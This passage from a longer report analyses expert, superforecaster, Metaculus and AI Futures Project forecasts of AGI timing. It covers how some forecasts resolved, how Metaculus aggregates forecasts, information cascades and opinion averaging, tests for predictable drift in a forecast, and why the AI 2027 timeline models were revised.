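On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance to 2065 or earlier. This 26-year range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. One expert called rapid progress by 2030 "unhinged", while another gave AGI a 35% chance by then.

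Profession explains little of this disagreement. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reports that only 7.8% of 408 comparisons between types of expert were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agree. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but on this panel they expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do. The participants and definitions differ, so this comparison can't show how much anyone's forecast changed.

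The repeated question is how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale from minor inventions to the rise of humans. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium").

| Average expected level, same people both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
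| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Nobody can check until 2040 whether experts and superforecasters converged on the truth. The institute shows panellists how their forecasts compare with other people's, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about AI.

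Individual forecasts moved a lot in both directions, which these averages don't show. About 15% of people raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, although all of them had lived through the same nine months of AI news. Some may have interpreted the news differently. Others may have worked out a new answer from scratch, as many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys seem to have done.

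Experts' average probability that AI would reach at least level 8 rose only slightly overall, from 63% to 70%. This multiplied the odds by about 1.4, less than the factor of 1.5 for a single monthly indicator in the two-group example.

The institute has since run two more waves, between May and July 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe them, but neither gives a new AGI date.

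### The dispute over the scenario question

In the panel's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields and does years of research in weeks or months. The moderate scenario lies between them. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

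The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, which made experts seem to give rapid progress a 23% chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that respondents had forecast a share of votes. The two can differ, since an analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

Two people with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%. Suppose one is sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 20% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 95% of the panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise 5% will. Her average is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, which is also 23%. If she had given the most likely share instead of the average, she would have answered 5%. Readers can't convert the published figure into a probability of rapid progress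 without knowing how respondents arrived at their answers.

The same commenter pointed out that the institute had left out the words "best match", which mattered because someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have had to count it as slow. The institute accepted both criticisms. Its paper and launch post now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

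The institute chose this awkward wording because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and pay people for predicting them correctly, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". The AGI question also depends on the panel's later opinion, but it is about how likely a majority is, so its 80% is a real probability. Even so, a panellist might give a late date because she expects her colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI.

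### How the forecasts have turned out

Several of the panel's forecasts have either resolved or been passed by actual results before their deadline. The table also draws on the October 2026 review by Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and so scored his own forecasts as well as the other panelists'.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts: 31% | 40.7% |
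| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts: 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Experts: 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
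| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | Experts: 10% | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026 |

The experts' first underestimate on FrontierMath was mild. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The later score of 94% was a much more serious miss, because the typical expert gave only a 25% chance to a score above 93% by 2030.

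The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was also far too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it within weeks, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. But the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three different ones. AI's ability had therefore grown less than the jump from one problem to five suggests, though even three correct answers would have beaten the experts' forecast.

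The miss on AI-assisted work may not be an underestimate. The institute had told panellists that the share was about 2% in late 2024, but the researchers who measured it have since revised their estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% were therefore predicting that the share would double, but if the midpoint is right, it grew by only about 40%.

On the Millennium Prize problems, the top quarter of experts gave at least a 20% chance by 2027 and the bottom quarter gave 3% or less. If the solution holds up, it favours a forecast of 20% over one of 3% by nearly 7 to 1. But some of the low forecasts reflected the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many sceptical panellists thought this made 2027 almost impossible however fast AI improved.

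Todd counts five of his own panel forecasts and says three were within his range of uncertainty and two were much too low. His count leaves out his forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, which he discusses separately and calls "woefully off". It includes forecasts that were still open, such as six hours for the time horizon and $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026. He says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may mean 2025.

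Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI suits his earlier argument that AGI might arrive by 2030, even though it counts against his own forecasts. He also had to judge long-range forecasts before their deadlines, which favours people who expected fast progress. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from about 0.27% at the end of 2024, and if that proves far too optimistic, nobody will know for years.

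Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People with short timelines made the same forecast, so its success can't show whose timeline is better. Company leaders' forecasts differ more from the rest. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, while the panel's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2030. Neither forecast has been resolved yet.

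GDP may be a poor guide to AGI. The median expert in Wave 10 expects advanced economies to grow only 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid by 2030, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. If experts expect such a modest effect 20 years after AI matches the best humans in most fields, the lack of a visible effect in 2026 is weak evidence about when AGI will come.

### Whether forecasters caught up

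The experts made their forecasts about FrontierMath in summer 2025, about LiveCodeBench Pro that winter and about time horizons the following spring. By the time they made the third forecast, they had seen AI exceed the first two. They expected fast progress, with the time horizon rising from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. But METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

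If forecasters had fully learned from their misses, some of their later forecasts should have been too high. Instead, all of them were too low or look set to be. But three related results are a small sample. The institute also asked about a different benchmark each time, and a person can learn that one test was easier than expected without changing their mind about another.

Todd thinks his forecasts had caught up with the pace of AI progress by the end of 2025. Earlier that year he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He later gave the faster trend more weight. His time-horizon forecast now looks about right and his revenue forecast may be too high, as one would expect if he had corrected a bias toward underestimating progress.

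### Why the AGI dates remain distant

The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, because AI falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay it. But it is easier to meet in most respects than the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 still gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, earlier than the panel's date for AGI. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts combines answers differently and panellists had to allow time for their colleagues to agree. Even so, it suggests that the definition doesn't fully explain the panel's later date.

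Panellists may also doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, a concern discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Many of the panel's written reasons suggest this. Sceptics argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Prize problem needs deep conceptual breakthroughs that current AI can't make. This doubt was reasonable but now looks wrong about mathematics. It may still be right about occupations whose results are harder to check than a proof.

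Some sceptics discounted evidence because of where it came from. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and expected to solve it within a year or 18 months. One panellist dismissed such predictions as coming from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". AI appears to have solved one of the problems a few months later than Hassabis predicted. Todd found that company leaders were generally only a little too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to expect whatever they promised in six months to take 6 to 18. The leaders' financial interest was a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but not to ignore them.

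The time-horizon forecasts are the clearest evidence that a prior slowed experts' updating. The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take between about 2.4 and 3.2 years. A demanding definition of AGI or doubt about what benchmarks mean can't explain this slowdown, because both questions were about the same benchmark. The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply.

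The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power or training data, and the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters expected a milder slowdown, with each doubling taking 10 to 20 months. They also changed their forecasts of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts did. The 2022 tournament might have suggested the opposite, since superforecasters there had seemed especially unlikely to change their forecasts.

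The institute could separate the explanations by asking the same people for their AGI dates again. Panellists who doubt benchmarks should raise their forecasts of test scores after underestimating them, but keep their AGI dates. Those with a strong prior that progress will be slow should change both a little, and those with a weak one should change both a lot.

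## Metaculus forecasts of AGI, copying and predictable drift

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has published only one set of dates for AGI. Metaculus users have forecast its arrival continuously since 2020, and their group forecast has changed direction several times. Users can see that forecast before they enter their own, so if their answers are similar, they may have reached the same view independently or copied it.

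### What the two questions ask

Anthony (2020) asked about an easier version of AGI in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admission exam), and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

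Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked about a harder version. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists four conditions for a single system:

- pass a two-hour Turing test like the 2022 tournament's, in which judges can send text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car, given instructions and suitable robotic equipment
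- average at least 90% on the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each

The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers credibly say it meets the conditions, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that it does. The answer is the date someone first described the system publicly, which may be later than the date it first worked.

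80,000 Hours thinks the harder question is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so the model car requirement could push the date well past the point when AI can do most remote work. But a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. The easier question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which is an awkward limit for models trained on much of the internet.

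In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users gave September 2027 as their median for the easier system and expected superintelligent AI about 28 months later, around January 2030. Their median for the harder system was later still, November 2030. Medians don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But if the forecasts are consistent, many users must expect superintelligent software to arrive before a robot can build a model car, which would make the harder question largely about robots.

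### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* says the site encourages people to explain their reasoning so that others can learn from it. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer the AGI questions are unusually interested in AI.

On a date question, each Metaculus forecaster spreads probability over possible dates. Metaculus averages everyone's latest distributions, leaving out bots by default and giving newer forecasts more weight. The published median is the date by which the cumulative probability of this average reaches 50%. If the forecasts are ranked from oldest to newest, the weight of the one in position *i* is proportional to e^√*i*. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 carry about half of the total weight.

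This makes it hard to separate changes of belief from changes of participants. Suppose 1,840 older forecasts give AGI by 2032 a 30% chance on average, and 60 newcomers give it 70%. The weighted probability becomes 50%, so the published median moves to 2032 although nobody has changed their mind. An unweighted average would be only 31%.

### The medians from 2020 to 2026

The early figures below come mostly from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones from Metaculus.

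| Date of forecast | Median for the harder question | Median for the easier question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | 2050 |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| Winter 2024–25 | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |
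| November 2026 or later | April 2030 | – |

The median for the harder question has moved both later and earlier. A reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* pointed out that it had drifted later throughout 2021 before dropping sharply in 2022 and 2023. It moved later by more than three years during 2025, then returned to April 2030 by the end of 2026. It can also change a lot within weeks. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded a median of April 2033 on 26 February 2026, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded September 2032 17 days later.

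The earliest dates are hard to compare with the later ones because few people gave them. According to The Decoder, the easier question had about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by spring 2023. Most of the forecasters behind the 2023 median therefore did not contribute to the 2020 median. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* listed 1,554 forecasters by late 2024.

Some of the fall was probably a real change of belief, because the Samotsvety team also moved its AGI dates much earlier between 2022 and 2023. In 2026 the number of people answering the harder question stayed at about 1,900 while the median moved more than two years earlier. That looks like existing users changing their minds, but with these weights a few dozen newcomers could have caused much of the shift. Comparing the forecasts of people who answered at both dates would settle this, except that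 it would miss those who had left because of their beliefs.

Metaculus' accuracy on AI questions was poor when the median fell furthest. Vasco Grilo gave the site's average Brier scores in a comment on a copy of the same post, by Leong (2023). Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecasts made | Community forecast, all questions | Community forecast, AI questions | Forecast weighted by track record, AI questions |
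|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before resolution | 0.127 | 0.240 (21 questions) | 0.119 |
| One year before resolution | 0.145 | 0.254 (13 questions) | 0.107 |

On AI questions, the community forecast was therefore hardly better than always answering 50%. The forecast in the last column, which gave more weight to people with good records, did much better. This suggests that some users knew more than the community median reflected. But 21 questions are a small sample, and Metaculus stopped using the weighted method in November 2024. The AGI medians in the table come from the community forecast.

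### Information cascades

People who can see others' forecasts may ignore useful information of their own. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of this in 1992. Suppose AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2035, and each forecaster has a private clue that is right two times in three. They answer "yes" or "no" in turn, and everyone hears the answers but not the clues.

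1. Ana gives the answer her clue suggests.
2. If Ben's clue agrees with Ana's answer, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If Ana and Ben gave the same answer, Cara repeats it even if her own clue points the other way, because two matching answers outweigh one clue.
4. Dan learns nothing from Cara's answer, since she would have given it whatever her clue was. He is in the same position as she was, so he repeats it too, and so does everyone after him.

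This is an information cascade. Ana and Ben agree on the right answer with probability 5/9 and on the wrong one with probability 2/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with Cara and Dan. About 29% (2/7) of the cascades that eventually form are on the wrong answer. Ana alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a thousand people answering in turn would do only slightly better than one. If 101 people wrote down their clues before hearing anyone else, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

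The group always reaches agreement in this model, so an observer cannot tell from the agreement whether a cascade is right or wrong.

Metaculus users are less likely to fall into a pure cascade because they give probabilities. If Ana's clue is "yes", she says 67%. Ben then says 80% if his clue agrees and 50% if it doesn't, so Cara can work out both clues and add her own. But she has to know how each person reached their number. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) explains that Metaculus users see the median and quartiles of the group's forecasts. These don't show how many people formed their own view and how many copied.

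Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't have too much influence. This cannot help much with questions that opened in 2020. Forecasters also read one another's work on other sites. By November 2026, Metaculus was displaying the AI Futures Project's latest timelines update beside the AGI question, and some participants in the 2022 tournament had deferred to Metaculus. A reader who treats these groups' forecasts as independent may count some evidence twice.

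Cascades can also end suddenly because they rest on little evidence. Ana and Ben's matching answers favour "yes" by only 2.5 to 1, and later answers add no evidence. A newcomer whose clue is right three times in four would trust it over the crowd and might start a reversal. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that nearly all the forecasters it followed who changed their AGI dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A reversed cascade would produce this pattern, but so would independent forecasters reacting to the same news.

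### Averaging other people's views

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, people never fully give up their original opinions. In each round, a person's new view is

*s* × (the average of other people's current views) + (1 − *s*) × (their own starting view),

where *s* is their openness to influence. Suppose two people start at 2030 and 2060, and both have an *s* of one half.

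| Round | Person who started at 2030 | Person who started at 2060 | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2030 | 2060 | 30 |
| 1 | 2045 | 2045 | 0 |
| 2 | 2037.5 | 2052.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 2041.25 | 2048.75 | 7.5 |
| Eventually | 2040 | 2050 | 10 |

The two agree completely after one round, so an observer who stopped there would not see them return to their starting views and settle ten years apart.

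Suppose two people forecast AGI in 2030 and 2060, and each then moves ten years toward the other's forecast. The gap between them shrinks from 30 years to 10, though neither has learned anything about AI, and their average stays at 2045. If AGI came in 2032, the first person's error would have grown from two years to eight, while the second's would have fallen from 28 years to 18.

A stubborn person can also move the average. If the person forecasting 2030 gives the other's view a weight of only 10%, while the other still gives theirs a weight of 50%, they settle at about 2032 and 2046. The average moves from 2045 to 2039 because one of them listened less, and it would move by the same amount however accurate the 2030 forecast was.

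The weight on a person's starting view resembles prior strength, but it stays constant, whereas a Bayesian's prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

Copying can also make a group respond slowly to news even when no member has a strong prior. Suppose an event moves every forecaster's own view from 2050 to 2040, but each publishes the average of their own view and the previous community median. The median moves to 2045, then 2042.5, 2041.25 and so on. An observer who saw these repeated shifts in the same direction might think the forecasters were reluctant to accept the evidence, although each had accepted it at once.

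### Kokotajlo's poll

Researchers can see how much people defer by asking them for two forecasts, one based on their own impressions and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in a poll attached to a LessWrong post about computing power. He reported that the forecasts based on people's own impressions had notably shorter timelines than the ones they made after deferring to others.

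Kokotajlo concluded that, at least in his community, people would have had shorter timelines on average without information cascades. He also thought that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet because they worried about seeming strange or spreading dangerous ideas. If so, people who deferred to the published forecasts relied on a sample that left out many short timelines.

The poll is weak evidence, as he said. Its respondents chose to answer a question under a post by a well-known advocate of short timelines, so their own impressions may have been unusually short. The gap shows that they thought deference should move them later, but not that a cascade had occurred. Someone whose own impression is 2035 and who respects several experts at 2050 should probably move later if those experts reached 2050 independently. Kokotajlo mentioned the poll while replying to someone with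 the opposite worry, that talk of short timelines as the accepted view could start a cascade when hardly anyone had published a solid case for them.

AI progress has since exceeded most forecasts on the interim questions that have resolved, so the respondents may have been better off trusting their own impressions. Even if they were, this evidence covers only one subject in one period. To learn whether deference generally helps, researchers would need both forecasts from the same people on many questions with known answers.

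### Which forecasts should not drift

The long fall in the Metaculus median between 2022 and 2023 might suggest that users' priors had been too strong and that they updated on the evidence only gradually, but this depends on what was drifting.

A forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by April 2030, should have no predictable drift. A forecaster who is at 30% but expects to be at 40% on average next year already has a reason to say 40%. A change in one direction can still be more likely than a change in the other. For example, a forecaster at 40% might see an 80% chance of rising to 45% and a 20% chance of falling to 20%, which gives an expected value of 40%.

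Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses this rule to limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If a person at 10% had a 60% chance of reaching 20%, their average future credence would be at least 12%, so they should already be at 12% or higher. In general, the chance of going from *p* to a higher probability *q* is at most *p*/*q*. Carlsmith had noticed that he and others became more worried about AI with each impressive new model, although they could have predicted that better models were coming.

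In spring 2023, Metaculus users gave the harder version of AGI a 50% chance of arriving by October 2031. If their forecast for that date had been 10% a year earlier, they should have given it at most a 20% chance of rising to 50%, so the rise would be surprising but not rare. If it had been 2%, the limit would have been 4%, and the rise would be much stronger evidence that the earlier forecast was too low. The 2022 median of 2057 is compatible with either 10% or 2%.

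A median date, by contrast, can drift predictably, most simply because time passes without AGI. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the median stays the same number of years away, so its date moves a year later every year until AGI arrives. The easier Metaculus question behaved much like this from late 2024 to June 2026, when its median stayed about two years away. With a constant chance and a two-year median, the probability of AGI not arriving in those 18 months would be 59%, so users had good reason to expect the date to move later.

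The passing of time without AGI may also explain part of the 2025 delay in forecasts on the harder question. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If they spread the first 25% evenly over time, about 11 percentage points of it fell before late October 2025, and AGI had not arrived by then. Removing that probability and rescaling the rest would move the median to about 2032. The published median was June 2033, so this would explain about half of the three-year delay.

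A forecaster can also expect their median to move earlier. Suppose they give AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060, so their median is 2060. Next year, they have a 70% chance of seeing evidence that raises the probability of 2030 to 55%, and a 30% chance of seeing evidence that lowers it to 5%. Weighted by their chances, the two probabilities average 40%, as they should. But the median moves to 2030 in the first case and stays at 2060 in the second, so it can only move earlier.

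The probability of AGI by a fixed date is therefore more useful than the median for detecting bias. The figures below give that probability for one date, estimated by linear interpolation between the published quartiles, including those Metaculus showed in about June 2026.

| Date of forecast | Approximate chance of the harder version of AGI by mid-April 2030 |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 50% |
| Late October 2025 | 33% |
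| About June 2026 | 32% |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | 44% |
| November 2026 or later | 50% |

After nearly two years of news, the group's forecast was back where it had started. The forecasts over this period show no sign of the steady one-way movement that strong priors would produce.

### How much a forecast should move

Forecasters can also update too much or too little without favouring either direction. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test for this that sums the squared changes in a person's probability until the event resolves. If the person starts at *p* and updates correctly, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*).

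For a forecaster who starts at 10% and updates correctly, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If they learn the answer all at once, they have a 10% chance of moving up by 0.9, a squared change of 0.81, and a 90% chance of moving down by 0.1, a squared change of 0.01. The average is 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09. The expected total is the same if they learn the answer through hundreds of small updates, because correct updating makes the changes uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to 0.09 as well.

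If a forecaster's total is well above this on average, they are overreacting to news, as people with overly weak priors would. If it is well below, they are probably holding on to their earlier view too firmly. Before an event resolves, the expected movement equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how uncertain the forecaster still is.

The squared changes in the Metaculus figures in the table above add up to about 0.047, but the group started and ended at 50%, so its uncertainty did not fall. This could mean that forecasters moved too much, the opposite of what strong priors would cause, or it could have other causes. Newcomers and the heavy weight on recent forecasts can move the group's forecast even when no individual changes theirs, and a perfectly rational person will sometimes be persuaded by misleading evidence and then change back.

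Repeated swings would be more suspicious. Someone who updates correctly has at most a 2/3 chance of going from 20% to 30%, and at most a 7/8 chance of then returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times in a row is under half a percent.

### Why one history cannot settle the matter

A steady climb can easily pass the Augenblick–Rabin test. If a person goes from 10% to 100% in nine steps of ten points, the squared changes add up to 0.09, which is exactly the expected total. A single jump from 10% to 100% gives 0.81, nine times the expected total, but it might be the right response to conclusive evidence. The test compares averages over many questions, and any one path can be far from the average even if nobody made a mistake.

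Well-calibrated forecasters will also sometimes go from a low probability to 100%. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and the forecaster's probability for those ten will rise from 10% to 100%. An observer who looked only at those ten would see forecasts that were always too low and always moved in the same direction. The sceptics in the two-group example followed a similar path, rising from 1% to 97% over 100 checks. Their prior favoured the wrong answer, but they gave every indicator its proper weight.

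AI progress is in some ways one such event, because the results that surprised forecasters are closely related. Forecasters can also err in the same direction for years because they are still learning how a process works. The economists Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson showed that Bayesians who had to learn the long-run behaviour of interest rates would have made predictable-looking errors much like those of professional forecasters.

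Researchers could get better evidence by tracking the same forecasters across many unrelated questions and checking whether a rise in their forecasts one month tends to be followed by another rise the next. If it does, the forecasters' priors are probably too strong, or they are copying a community median that responds slowly. To tell which, researchers could hide the median from a random subset of the forecasters. If the pattern disappeared in that group, copying would be the likely cause.

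A drift that looks obvious can still be useless for prediction. In 2023, the LessWrong version of Leong's post included a straight line fitted to the Metaculus medians, which had been moving about 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend continued, the predicted date of AGI would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since the start of 2022 put that point at 31 October 2023. A user who trusted either line would have moved their forecast years earlier to get ahead of other forecasters. In October 2025, the Metaculus median was October 2033.

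## The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to follow than the Metaculus median, whose movements nobody can explain with certainty. The group's few members publish a model of AI progress, give forecasts under their own names and explain most of their revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Between April 2025 and November 2026, its members moved their forecast dates later by years, then earlier again in steps.

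### A scenario set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year was the group's mode, or single most likely year, for AGI, though many readers took it as the group's forecast. Their medians were later because they thought AGI might take much longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. When the group published new medians in December 2025, some journalists compared them with the old mode and reported too large a delay. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the correction that followed.

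The group has also changed the milestones it forecasts. A superhuman coder is better than the best human programmers. The automated coder milestone is slightly less demanding. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher would make the company's human researchers unnecessary too.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
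|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

These dates are not directly comparable because the milestone and the assumptions behind them changed. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2029. By August 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, around late 2028, so his view had changed by more than the one-year difference between the dates. Since August the group has also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Before then, it had not made clear whether it was assuming this.

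### Assumptions that act as priors

The April 2025 model extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the task length a superhuman coder would have to manage. The group had to choose both that length and the shape of the curve leading to it, and no one had observed either.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected to the group's use of superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. As a simplified example of how much this matters, suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks, the next doubling takes four months, and a work-year is 2,000 hours.

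| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | Months, if every doubling takes four | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 11.0 | 44 | 27 |
| 3 work-years | 12.6 | 50 | 29 |
| 125 work-years | 17.9 | 72 | 34 |

On the accelerating curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, so the required length hardly affects the date. But the curves are similar at first. Three doublings take 12 months on the steady curve and just under 11 on the accelerating one, a difference that noise in the measurements could easily hide. If a forecaster is sure of either curve, that assumption determines much of the forecast before any new results come in.

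In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted that some of the criticisms were useful for its next model. It also agreed that it had described the old model unclearly, since even the version labelled "exponential" sped up once AI began to help with research. It paid titotal a $500 bounty. But it kept superexponential growth as a possibility because its members argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point AI's time horizon would be infinite.

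A physicist disputed this in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog. He wrote that chess engines are far better than any person and still improve at a steady rate, and that an AI that could reliably do month-long tasks might already be a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo called this view reasonable and said the model could represent it. In the simplified calculation, AI takes about 30 months to reach one-month tasks if doublings stay steady, almost the same time it takes to reach tasks of three work-years if doublings speed up. Two forecasters with these opposite assumptions can therefore give the same date. If doublings then keep taking four months, the forecaster who assumed a steady rate should keep that date, and the one who assumed acceleration should move it later.

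The other influential assumption is how much AI will speed up AI research before it can do all of that research itself. Suppose developing an automated coder would take six more years at the normal pace of progress. If AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast on average, it would take five years, and if AI doubles the pace, it would take three. For most of the group's history, the best evidence about the size of this speedup was people's own impressions of how much AI helped them.

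### What prompted each revision

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). The group said the change came more from better modelling than from new evidence. In particular, it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

A forecaster who finds a mistake in their reasoning should correct it without waiting for news. But a correction of several years also shows how uncertain the old forecast was, because a model's spread of dates usually leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Lifland had tried to allow for this by forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030, when the April 2025 model gave December 2028. In December he again chose a later date than the model's, mid-2032 instead of late 2030. Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder was less than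 five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

The April 2026 revision relied more on new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added results for three recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and adopted METR's revised set of tasks, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

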